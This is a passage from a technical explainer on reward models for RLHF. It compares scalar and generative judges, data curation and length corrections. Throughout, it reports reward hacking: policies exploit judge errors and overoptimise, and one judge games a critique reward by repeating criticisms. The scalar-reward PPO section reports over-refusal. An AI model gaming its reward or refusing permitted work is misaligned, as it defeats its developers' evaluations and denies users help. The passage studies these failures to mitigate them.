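With a Gemma backbone of 2 billion parameters and 400,000 preference pairs, this raised accuracy on familiar data only from 72.1% to 73.2%, but raised it from 73.4% to 79.8% on HHH-Alignment, an unfamiliar test of helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. With 40,000 pairs, the gain on HHH-Alignment was larger, from 70.3% to 78.7%. Freezing the backbone gave only 66.4% on that test with the larger dataset, so the hidden states need to change during reward training.

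The method also helped in PPO, where Yang and colleagues used a larger reward model as the reference. When the policy trained on ordinary reward models, the reference reward began to fall early while the proxy reward rose. With the regularised model, both rose. But the PPO prompts came from the same dataset as the preference pairs, which made the test easier.

*Bradley–Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested the regularised reward model on prompts from a different dataset. Using it in PPO still improved the reference reward. In best-of-N sampling, however, the reference reward fell as N grew, so the method did not fully prevent overoptimisation on unfamiliar prompts.

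Their alternative adds a second linear layer, which predicts ratings for qualities such as helpfulness, correctness and verbosity. The training loss is the usual preference loss plus the squared error of the predicted ratings. Two answers with the same preference label can have different ratings, so the hidden states have to preserve distinctions that the label omits.

This joint training did better than the earlier methods in both PPO and best-of-N sampling. Using only the preference score worked about as well as averaging it with the predicted ratings, so the ratings seem to have helped by improving the hidden states. The finished reward model could still output one number. Training two separate reward models and combining their scores was less reliable. In best-of-N sampling, it did worse than an ordinary reward model because the model trained on the scarce ratings was weak.

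Zhang and colleagues also prove that, under certain conditions, a response's average predicted rating is at least c times its preference score minus a constant ε. A higher score guarantees a higher minimum rating, but not a higher rating. If c = 0.5 and ε = 1, scores of 4 and 2 guarantee ratings of at least 1 and 0, but the response that scored 2 could still have the higher rating. The experiments also leave some doubt, because the backbone and the policy were both 2-billion-parameter Gemma models and the reference was another learned scalar.

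### Training against shortcuts

Two methods from 2026 try to stop a reward model from relying on shortcut features without naming each feature in advance. Duan, Rong and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling*, compute the score as

r(x, y) = θ₁Φ₁ + θ₂Φ₂ + … + θ_KΦ_K.

Each θ measures how strongly a response shows one learned factor, and each Φ is that factor's weight, which is the same for all responses. Both are non-negative. The model learns a probability distribution for each θ and Φ, and a penalty favours distributions concentrated near zero. The model must therefore explain people's choices with few factors, and a factor that mostly tracks length may end up with almost no weight.

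With the same 2-billion-parameter Gemma backbone and 40,000 pairs, this method reached 83.6% on HHH-Alignment, compared with 70.3% for ordinary training and 78.7% for regularised hidden states. Duan and colleagues also tested it on the hard part of RM-Bench, where the worse responses are longer and better formatted. The correlation between length and score fell from 0.49 to 0.12.

The policy training results are less convincing. Duan and colleagues used a larger version of the reward model to train two Llama policies with PPO and tested them on eight benchmarks. They report average gains of 12.2 and 6.6 points, but their averages for the starting policies do not match the individual scores. Recalculating those averages gives gains of 7.5 and 0.2 points. Most of the first policy's gain came from a trivia test and a reading test, and its other six scores rose by 0.6 points on average. For the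 second policy, four of the five competing reward methods had higher averages.

Two human experts also compared 50 pairs of answers from the first policy before and after PPO. On average, they preferred the post-PPO answer 51% of the time and the pre-PPO answer 31%. This suggests that the training helped, but it doesn't show that an ordinary reward model would have helped less.

The other method, *DynaCF* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026), gives less weight to preference pairs that seem to teach shortcuts. Simple rules rewrite the preferred response to neutralise its formatting, verbosity or tone while keeping its content. If the score gap between the preferred and rejected responses changes a lot, the pair gets a lower weight in the Bradley–Terry loss. Suppose the original gap is 1.2 and two rewrites give gaps of 0.9 and 0.7. The average change is 0.4, so the pair's weight falls from 1 to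 0.6. A rewrite that reverses the ranking lowers the weight further, but never below 0.1.

Training on paraphrases penalises differences between the scores of two versions of the same text. *DynaCF* uses the rewritten versions only to set the weights. It recalculates these throughout training because a model's shortcuts change as it learns. Calculating the weights once, before training, lowered accuracy on the hard part of RM-Bench from 41.3% to 38.5%, while recalculating them throughout raised it to 50.0%.

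That result, for a 4-billion-parameter backbone, only brings the model up to chance. With 8 billion parameters, accuracy rose from 49.8% to 54.4%, but the overall score on RewardBench 2 rose only from 67.9 to 68.0. Liu and colleagues did not train a policy with the resulting reward models, so the effect on RLHF is unknown.

### What better data achieved

The largest improvement came without a change to the reward model's design. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) trained ordinary scalar reward models with the plain Bradley–Terry loss on 26 million carefully selected preference pairs. Its model built on Llama 3.1 8B averaged 85.8 on seven benchmarks, compared with 69.1 for its predecessor, also built on an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model, and 73.8 for the best earlier open model, which had 70 billion parameters. On the hard part of RM-Bench, accuracy rose from the predecessor's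 49.3% to 86.5%.

The project started with about 40 million pairs, mostly from public datasets. People checked some of the labels, using search engines for facts and running code when needed. Language models then labelled more pairs, with similar human-checked examples in their prompts. In each of eight rounds, the researchers looked for new pairs that resembled ones the current reward model had got wrong. Finally, they used two reward models and more language-model labelling to filter the millions of remaining pairs automatically.

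Adding 12 million unfiltered preference pairs did not improve the starting model, whereas 290,000 selected pairs were enough to beat the best earlier open model. In a smaller test, having language models check the labels without human examples raised the average score by 0.1 points, while human checking raised it by 2.3.

Many of the original labels were wrong. Liu and colleagues found that people agreed with the filter's reversal 92% of the time in a sample of pairs whose labels it had reversed. Adding discarded pairs with their labels reversed raised the 8-billion-parameter model's average from 85.8 to 88.6.

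Better data also helped more than special training objectives in the few available comparisons. A published Gemma 2 2B reward model with regularised hidden states averaged 65.8 on the seven benchmarks, while one trained with the plain loss on the selected pairs averaged 74.0. Among reward models built on Gemma 2 27B, all those with modified losses had lower averages than the earlier Skywork model with the plain loss, some slightly and others considerably. These models also differed in training data, so the comparisons don't rule out a benefit from combining good data with a better objective.

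The gains carried over to policy training. The table shows average scores on four chat benchmarks before and after reinforcement learning with different Skywork reward models.

| Reward model | Llama 3.1 8B policy | Qwen2.5 7B policy |
|---|---|---|
| None (before reinforcement learning) | 33.2 | 40.0 |
| Earlier version, Llama 8B | 31.6 | 45.9 |
| Earlier version, Gemma 2 27B | 34.4 | 49.0 |
| V2, Qwen3 4B | 38.2 | 50.2 |
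| V2, Llama 3.1 8B | 40.9 | 52.3 |

The best reward model was built on Llama, yet it improved the Qwen policy more than the Llama policy (12.3 points versus 7.7). A reward model can therefore work well across model families. Malik and colleagues had poor results with mismatched lineages, but they used different reward models and tests, so the findings don't contradict each other. The experiment did not test how the reward models would handle unfamiliar prompts in policy training, because its prompts came from the project's own pool of preference data.

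The Llama 3.1 8B version still led RewardBench 2 when Fein and colleagues tested it for their 2026 paper. Its success with an ordinary linear layer and loss suggests that many of the errors critics attribute to the scalar format were caused by bad labels and the hidden states that reward models learn from them.

### Failures that remain

Even with better data, the backbone still affected the reward model's scores. After training on the same 26 million pairs, the reward model built on Qwen2.5 7B averaged 75.4 on the seven benchmarks, compared with 79.3 for Qwen3 8B, 82.8 for Gemma 2 9B and 85.8 for Llama 3.1 8B. The best reward model was also not useful for every policy. The Llama version, which did so well in chat training, raised a small Qwen model's average on mathematics competitions by less than a point.

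Several biases also remained. Three of the five reward models that Fein and colleagues tested came from the Skywork-Reward-V2 series, and these three still penalised uncertainty and often favoured a user's wrong suggestion.

Circular preferences also remain out of reach for any repair that keeps a fixed score for each response, including ensembles and on-policy data.

Corrections for a known bias can fail when the policy's responses differ from the texts used to design them. Fein and colleagues note that many length corrections are based on how score varies with length across all prompts. Complex questions may get longer and better answers, so length and score can correlate even if the reward model has no length bias among answers to the same question. Subtracting that correlation would then penalise good long answers in best-of-N sampling.

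Lamparth and colleagues reviewed 30 published works on reducing bias in preference learning. None reported enough evidence to show that its method had removed a bias without strengthening another or making the policy worse. The choice of test also matters, because in their own experiment with a length penalty, accuracy fell on open-ended questions but not on the multiple-choice benchmark MMLU.

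## Reward models that write text

Better preference data removed many errors without changing what a reward model outputs. Other researchers have had reward models write text instead of outputting a scalar. A scalar reward model discards the layer that a language model uses to generate text, and critics of scalars argue that keeping this layer would preserve more of what the backbone learned in pretraining. Text can also state the reasons for a judgement. An early version had the reward model rewrite the policy's responses, while current versions have it judge them, often after writing out some reasoning.

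### Learning to rewrite the worse response

Zhou, Ji and colleagues (2024), in *Sequence to Sequence Reward Modeling*, trained a reward model to write from ordinary preference pairs. They used each pair twice. Given the prompt and the rejected response, the model learned to write the chosen response. Given the prompt and the chosen response, it learned to copy it. The loss for a pair is

−log P(chosen | x, rejected) − log P(chosen | x, chosen).

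The first term trains the model to correct a bad response, and the second trains it to leave a good one unchanged. Every token of the chosen response contributes to this loss, whereas the Bradley–Terry loss depends only on the difference between two scores.

During policy training, the finished model turns each response into a series of token rewards:

1. It reads the prompt and the response and writes its own version. Each token of the response earns +1 until the two versions first differ.
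2. From that point on, it predicts each next token from the text that the policy actually wrote. A token that differs from the prediction earns −1, and one that matches earns 0.

Suppose the policy summarises a conversation as "Ana will bring the long report on Friday", and the reward model's version is "Ana will bring the report on Friday". If each word is one token, the first four words earn +1 each. "Long" earns −1 because the reward model predicted "report". If it predicts the remaining three words correctly, they earn 0. A good paraphrase keeps its reward only if the reward model copies it.

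PPO can use these token rewards directly. In another variant, Zhou and colleagues added them up into a single reward for the response, which would be 3 for Ana's summary. Comparing this variant with ordinary PPO helps show how much the new reward model improves results, and comparing it with the token-reward version helps show how much finer feedback adds.

The policies were Gemma 2B and Llama 2 7B. In a dialogue-summary dataset, the preferred summary was the longer one 61% of the time, so length was a mild shortcut feature. The table shows the average length of the summaries and how often GPT-4 preferred them to the starting policy's.

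| Training | 2B length | 2B win rate | 7B length | 7B win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | 147.3 | 50% | 146.7 | 50% |
| PPO with a scalar reward model | 162.2 | 61% | 164.1 | 54% |
| PPO with summed token rewards | 145.3 | 80% | 144.2 | 78% |
| PPO with separate token rewards | 149.2 | 83% | 145.0 | 81% |

The paper gives the length change for ordinary PPO at 7B as 27.31, but the two lengths printed beside it differ by only 17.41. Both figures are far larger than the changes of about 2 under the new reward model.

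Summing the token rewards kept almost all of the benefit, so finer feedback does not explain the stable lengths, but the scoring rule might. Once a response departs from the reward model's version, each further token can earn only 0 or −1, so the policy gains nothing by continuing. When Zhou and colleagues used only the negative rewards in a safety task, the 2B policy wrote nothing 68.5% of the time and the 7B policy 86% of the time. The experiment therefore cannot show that training on text removed the length bias by itself.

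In the same safety task, ordinary PPO made the policies refuse too many requests. A separate learned reward model scored the policies' helpfulness, and GPT-4 compared the safety of their responses with that of the starting policy's responses.

| Training | 2B helpfulness | 2B safety win rate | 7B helpfulness | 7B safety win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | −3.45 | 50% | −2.65 | 50% |
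| PPO with a scalar reward model | −9.57 | 59% | −12.23 | 60% |
| PPO with summed token rewards | −9.16 | 71% | −8.22 | 64% |
| PPO with separate token rewards | −4.14 | 88% | −4.03 | 81% |

Here the finer feedback accounted for most of the improvement. The summed rewards avoided only 7% of the helpfulness loss at 2B and 42% at 7B, while the separate token rewards avoided 89% and 86%. On MT-Bench, a test of general conversation, most of the 2B policy's improvement over ordinary PPO came with the summed rewards. Ordinary PPO lowered its score from 5.59 to 5.09, but the policy scored 5.45 with summed rewards and 5.52 with separate ones.

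Zhou and colleagues also tested new prompts by training the reward models on summaries of Reddit posts and then running PPO on news articles. With the scalar reward model, the policies beat their starting versions 57% of the time at 2B and 62% at 7B. With token rewards, they won 75% of the time at 2B and 74% at 7B. This test did not include the summed variant, so it doesn't show which of the two changes helped.

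All these win rates measure agreement with GPT-4, which had also labelled the dialogue-summary pairs. Both kinds of reward model learned from the same labels, but a model that learns to write the preferred summaries may pick up more of the wording GPT-4 likes. People supplied the Reddit preferences, and token rewards still beat ordinary PPO there in about 70% of GPT-4's comparisons.

### How a verdict becomes a reward

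A generative reward model usually works as a judge. It takes the user's request and one or two responses as input and outputs a verdict such as "A", "Yes" or a grade. The policy's training algorithm still needs a number for each response or a label showing which of two responses is better.

DPO can use a verdict on two responses directly, by treating one as chosen and the other as rejected. GRPO needs a number for each response. The judge can write grades, or a tournament between the responses can turn verdicts into a ranking. A further option is to use the probability of the verdict. In *RLBFF* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), the judge decides whether one response satisfies a stated principle, such as clarity or accuracy, and the reward is

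log P(Yes) − log P(No).

If the judge gives "Yes" a probability of 0.9 and "No" a probability of 0.1, the reward is log 9, or about 2.2.

When the judge answers without reasoning first, this reward is less different from a scalar than it appears. Each log-probability is w · h, the token's weights applied to the hidden state, minus a term that all tokens share. That term cancels, leaving

log P(Yes) − log P(No) = (w_Yes − w_No) · h.

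This is a weighted sum of the numbers in one hidden state, like the output of a scalar reward model's linear layer. The weights start from pretraining instead of random values, and the prompt can specify what to look for, but the judgement still depends on a single direction in that hidden state. A judge that reads two responses and immediately answers "A" or "B" has the same kind of output layer, although its preferences need not be transitive. Writing out reasoning first makes a bigger difference, because the judge can use each sentence it has written when it produces the next.

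The *RLBFF* paper classes the one-word judge as a scalar reward model. Wang and colleagues trained it on principles they extracted from people's written comments on responses. They kept a principle only if all three annotators had made a similar point, which cut the number from 1.2 million to about 100,000. Merging principles with the same meaning left 33,000. The judge scored 83.6 on RM-Bench, compared with 78.5 for a Bradley–Terry model trained on the same prompts and responses. On JudgeBench, which tests knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and code, the judge scored 76.3 and the Bradley–Terry model scored 68.9.

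The judge had an advantage in these tests because its prompt named the principle that best suited each part of the benchmark. When the prompt always named "accuracy of information", its scores fell to 81.9 and 70.9, and it lost most of its lead on JudgeBench. On the hard part of RM-Bench, where the worse response looks better, it still scored 79.6 against 64.2. The written comments may have taught it to separate substance from style, a distinction that a preference label alone does not include.

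### How Nvidia used a written judge

Nvidia chose a generative reward model for the language model Nemotron 3 Nano because other groups had found that such models generalise better than Bradley–Terry models and reduce the risk of reward hacking. The reward model, a Qwen3 model with 235 billion parameters, reads a conversation and two possible replies, reasons about their strengths and weaknesses, and grades each reply's helpfulness from 1 to 5. It then compares the two on a scale from 1 (the first is far better) to 6 (the second is far better).

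Nvidia trained the judge with GRPO on human preferences and synthetic safety data. The judge's reward fell by 10 if its output was badly formatted, and by one for each point of error in the two grades and the comparison score. Nvidia also showed the judge each pair of responses in both orders, so that it would not learn to favour a response for its position.

During RLHF, the policy wrote 16 responses to each prompt. Comparing every pair would have taken 120 judgements, so Nvidia arranged the responses in a circle and compared each one only with the next, which took 16. Each response appeared once as the first in a pair and once as the second, and its reward was the average of its two grades.

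Whole-number grades often tie, which would leave the policy with nothing to learn from. Nvidia therefore used the comparison score to break ties. If the comparison score is c, the first response gains 3.5 − c and the second loses the same amount. Two responses that both have a grade of 4, with a comparison score of 2, end up with 5.5 and 2.5. Tied responses can therefore end up further apart than responses whose grades differ by one point.

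With these rewards alone, responses quickly became longer. Most of the growth was in the policy's reasoning, which the judge was not given, so Nvidia did not consider it reward hacking. Longer reasoning led to better grades, so the policy came to reason for longer even on prompts that needed little reasoning.

Nvidia added a simple formula to control length, which the written judge had not done. Within each group, the response with the shortest reasoning gets a weight of 1 and the one with the longest gets 0. The adjustment to each response's reward is half the difference between its weight and the group's average. For three responses with 1,000, 2,000 and 3,000 tokens of reasoning, the adjustments are +0.25, 0 and −0.25. A separate adjustment of the same kind applies to the length of the final answer. The shortest response also earns a bonus, but only if its grade is among the best in the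 group. Verbosity fell by 30% during training without a loss of accuracy.

*Nemotron-Cascade 2* describes an RLHF stage with the same kind of judge and the same length correction, but its developers ran all 120 comparisons to get a better training signal. The stage lasted only about 30 steps. To protect the policy's other abilities, the developers added a KL penalty, which they had left out of the earlier reinforcement-learning stages.

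They trained only on responses that included reasoning. Adding responses without reasoning slightly improved chat scores but damaged instruction following so much that the policy could not fully recover what it had learned in an earlier stage. Chat quality and instruction following had also conflicted under the scalar reward model in the first Nemotron-Cascade, so using a reward model that writes text did not remove the conflict.

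The same project gives further evidence for finer-grained feedback. Its developers compared RLHF with distillation, which rewards each token to which a teacher model assigns a higher probability than the policy does. On the creative-writing part of Arena-Hard v2, RLHF raised the score from 40.6 to 71.2 in 160 steps, while distillation reached 71.0 in 52. On hard prompts, distillation ended with a higher score than RLHF, 85.5 against 80.7. But one of the teachers had already been trained with RLHF, and the step count for distillation doesn't include that teacher's training.

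### Accuracy at different sizes

*Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared scalar and generative reward models on seven benchmarks. The generative models came from three training methods, each applied to a 7-billion- and a 32-billion-parameter backbone.

| Reward models | Parameters | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Three scalar models | 8 billion | 65.7% to 68.7% |
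| One scalar model | 70 billion | 71.8% |
| Three generative models | 7 billion | 57.6% to 63.4% |
| Three generative models | 32 billion | 70.1% to 73.0% |
| Generative backbone without judge training | 7 billion | 52.1% |
| Generative backbone without judge training | 32 billion | 66.7% |

The paper prints 64.8% for the best 7-billion-parameter generative model, but its seven scores average 63.4%.

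Scalar models scored higher at the smaller size, but increasing the size to 70 billion parameters raised the best scalar model's score by only about 3 points. The generative models gained between 10 and 13 points when scaled from 7 to 32 billion parameters. Wang and colleagues at Alibaba conclude that generative reward models benefit more from increased size.

The backbones without judge training gained even more, almost 15 points. A judge that reasons in writing depends on how well its backbone can reason, and the small backbone was weak. The scalar models also had different developers, backbones and preference data. Only one of them was large, and two of the three 32-billion-parameter generative models scored below it.

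*Fast-Slow Thinking RM* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) shows that better preference data can more than make up for a scalar reward model's smaller size. The large scalar model from the Alibaba comparison averaged 79.7 across RewardBench, RM-Bench and JudgeBench. The Skywork-Reward-V2 scalar built on Qwen3 8B averaged 83.2 with about a ninth of the parameters.

Wu and colleagues also isolated the effect of reasoning better than most comparisons do. They trained one Qwen3 8B judge both to answer "A" or "B" at once and to reason in writing first. The finished model averaged 77.6 when it answered at once and 84.2 when it reasoned, although the last training stage covered only the reasoning mode.

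With reasoning, this judge slightly outscored the Skywork scalar on the same backbone overall, although it was trained on 20,000 examples and Skywork on 26 million pairs. The lead came entirely from RM-Bench, where the judge scored 88.2 and the scalar 82.6. The scalar scored higher on RewardBench (93.7 to 91.9) and JudgeBench (73.4 to 72.4). Written reasoning may therefore do more to reduce the preference data a developer needs than to raise the best accuracy they can reach.

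### Accurate judges and useful trainers

A more accurate scalar reward model or judge does not always train a better policy. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, 2026) studies this mismatch in creative writing, where no program can check the result.

The researchers started with pairs of Reddit stories written for the same prompt and treated the story with more votes as the preferred one. They trained a Qwen3 model with 32 billion parameters on 21,000 of these pairs to serve as the reference. It agreed with the votes on 79% of 1,000 held-out pairs. They then used the reference to label other pairs of stories and trained smaller Qwen3 judges, with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, on those labels.

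At each model size, one judge named the better story immediately and was trained on the correct answers by supervised fine-tuning. A second judge reasoned in writing first and was trained by GRPO, with a reward for reaching the correct verdict. The reasoning judges agreed with the reference answers more often at every size. GRPO raised the 4-billion-parameter judge's accuracy from 60.0% to 83.2%, while training it to imitate a larger model's reasoning gave only 64.7%.

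The researchers then used each judge to train policies by online DPO. For each prompt, the policy wrote two new stories, so the judge always compared on-policy text. The judge compared each pair in both orders, and the researchers discarded the pair if the verdicts contradicted each other. Otherwise, the DPO loss made the winning story more likely relative to the losing one.

Every ten steps, the policy wrote stories for a fixed set of prompts. The reference compared these stories with those from other policies and other stages of training, and the researchers converted the results into Elo ratings. On this scale, a policy with a 100-point lead should win 64% of comparisons. The table gives the difference between the highest ratings that the two kinds of judge produced.

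| Policy parameters | Judge parameters | Lead of the answer-only judge |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 4 billion | −35 |
| 1.7 billion | 4 billion | +113 |
| 4 billion | 0.6 billion | +41 |
| 4 billion | 1.7 billion | +145 |
| 4 billion | 4 billion | +135 |
| 4 billion | 8 billion | +41 |
| 4 billion | 14 billion | +269 |
| 8 billion | 4 billion | +302 |

Training with the judges that only answered produced the better policy in seven of the eight settings. The average lead was 126 points, which corresponds to winning 67% of comparisons. In five settings, the 95% interval for the lead was entirely above zero. These intervals cover only the uncertainty in the reference's comparisons, not variation between training runs, because each policy and judge was trained once.

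Policies trained by reasoning judges also lost more after their peak, 130 points on average compared with 60. One 4-billion-parameter policy was clearly overoptimised: between steps 320 and 460, its rating from its own reasoning judge rose from 1,808 to 1,972, while its rating from the reference fell from 803 to 501. The policy learned to exploit the judge's errors even though the judge wrote out its reasoning for every verdict.

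Training a judge for longer could also make it less useful. A 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge was 79.2% accurate after 250 steps and 82.3% after 300, but the 250-step version produced the better policy. Similarly, the judges that became more accurate on another model's answers did not produce better policies.

The DPO loss helps to explain how this can happen. Let Δ be how much training has raised the log-probability of the truly better story, minus the same quantity for the worse one. A correct verdict gives a loss of −log σ(βΔ), and a wrong verdict gives −log σ(−βΔ). The gradients of these two losses differ by

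β∇Δ.

This difference depends on the pair of stories, so two judges with the same error rate can push a policy in different directions if they make mistakes on different pairs. The accuracy test also used human-written stories, while training used stories the policy wrote. Raychev and colleagues suggest that rewarding the reasoning judges for correct verdicts may have taught them arguments that worked on human-written stories and failed on the policy's, but they did not test this.

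The two kinds of judge learned by different methods, so the experiment does not show that reasoning made the judges worse for training. It also includes no reward model with a linear scoring layer, so it does not compare text with an ordinary scalar reward. The answer-only judge is similar to such a model because its verdict depends on a weighted sum of one hidden state, but it reads both stories together.

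A more serious doubt is that the reference was an answer-only Qwen3 model, so it may share biases with the answer-only judges that people don't have. When a much larger Qwen3 model compared the best policies in two of the settings, it preferred the answer-only judge's policy in 42 of 80 cases, which is too close to half to confirm the advantage. In one setting, 94% of the stories from the answer-only judge's best policy opened with the same line, which anyone reading several of them would notice at once.

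The size of the judge still affected the quality of the policy. Among the answer-only judges, the largest trained the best 4-billion-parameter policy, with a peak rating of 1,719, even though the judge had more than three times as many parameters as the policy. Among the reasoning judges, the 8-billion-parameter one did slightly better than the 14-billion-parameter one, at 1,507 against 1,451. Under a 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge, the 8-billion-parameter policy peaked at about step 130 and the 4-billion-parameter policy at about step 320, possibly because the larger policy found the judge's errors sooner.

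*RLBFF* provides the missing comparison with a linear scoring layer, and the reasoning judge produced the better policy. Wang and colleagues trained Qwen3-32B with GRPO against either a reasoning judge or their Bradley–Terry model. The policy's score on Arena-Hard v2 rose from 44.0 to 55.6 with the judge and to 47.5 with the Bradley–Terry model. On WildBench, another chat benchmark, it rose from 67.6 to 70.3 with the judge but fell slightly to 67.4 with the Bradley–Terry model.

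This result has several possible causes too. The judge and the policy were both built on Qwen3-32B, while the scalar reward model was built on Llama 3.3 70B. Malik and colleagues had found that even an accurate reward model can fail as a training signal when its lineage differs from the policy's. The judge also learned from principles in people's written comments, and each training prompt came with a principle to judge by.

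### What a written judgement costs

*RLBFF* reports that a scalar reward model takes less than 0.1 seconds per task, while a generative one that reasons takes more than 10. The RLHF stage of *Nemotron-Cascade 2* used 128 prompts per step with 16 responses each. A scalar reward model would produce 2,048 scores per step, which would take less than four minutes at 0.1 seconds each. A generative model that compared every pair of responses to the same prompt would make 15,360 judgements, which would take about 43 hours at 10 seconds each. Nvidia's circle would cut this to less than six hours. Developers spread the work over many processors, so a step takes far less time, but they still pay for all the computation.

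Wu and colleagues had their judge reason only when its immediate answer was uncertain. The judge first computes the probabilities of "A" and "B", and reasons only if these are close together and it also gives noticeable probability to words that are not valid answers. This used 22.5% fewer tokens than always reasoning, with the same average accuracy.

The saving was 39% on RewardBench but only 6% on JudgeBench, whose pairs are harder to judge. Policy training may be more like JudgeBench, because two responses from the same policy are often similar in quality. If so, a developer would save little during training, where most of the judging takes place.

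### Old errors in a new form

Judges that compare two responses can favour one because of its position, an error that a reward model scoring each text separately cannot make. In the *RLBFF* tests, RewardAnything, a public 8-billion-parameter judge, was right on 77.1% of JudgeBench pairs when the better response came first and on 65.1% when it came second. It was right in both orders on 62.6% of pairs.

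Reasoning can also narrow the criteria a judge applies. Wang and colleagues used human annotations to build PrincipleBench, a test of qualities such as clarity, relevance and lack of repetition. Their reasoning judge scored 83.8, while the four scalar models they tested scored 87.5 to 91.6. The judge rated responses one at a time, so position bias cannot explain its lower score. Wang and colleagues suspect that judges built on reasoning models focus on correctness because their backbones had learned to do so.

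A judge's written explanation may not be the real basis for its verdict. The Alibaba researchers compared judges' critiques with human ones and found that the explanation was poor in 26% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's correct verdicts and 44% of those from a 7-billion-parameter judge. In one example, a judge picked the better of two essays on the causes of the French Revolution but wrote that both were factually accurate, while the human critic had rejected the other essay for its historical errors. A guess between two verdicts is right half the time, so rewarding correct verdicts also rewards bad reasoning.

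To fix this, they gave the judge extra reward when its critique made the same main points as a person's, but the judge learned to exploit this reward. When the score depended on how many of the person's points the critique covered, the judge produced far too many criticisms. With a more balanced score, after long training it repeated the same criticism over and over.

Most preference pairs have no human critique, so the researchers trained a second model, a scalar reward model with a single-output linear layer, to predict the score that a critique would have received. This model became less accurate as the judge's writing changed during training, which is the same kind of distribution shift that causes problems in RLHF, and the researchers had to keep updating it on new critiques.

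The extra supervision was still worthwhile. The researchers trained two copies of a 7-billion-parameter policy, one with a judge that had been rewarded for both its critiques and its verdicts, and the other with a judge rewarded only for its verdicts. Four language models compared the two policies and chose the first in 52% of cases and the second in 39%. In best-of-N sampling on the coding benchmark HumanEval+, using the verdict-only judge to choose among eight responses lowered accuracy from 77.1% for a single response to 75.0%, while using the other judge raised it to 86.0%. Both judges wrote critiques before choosing, so the difference came from what their training had rewarded.
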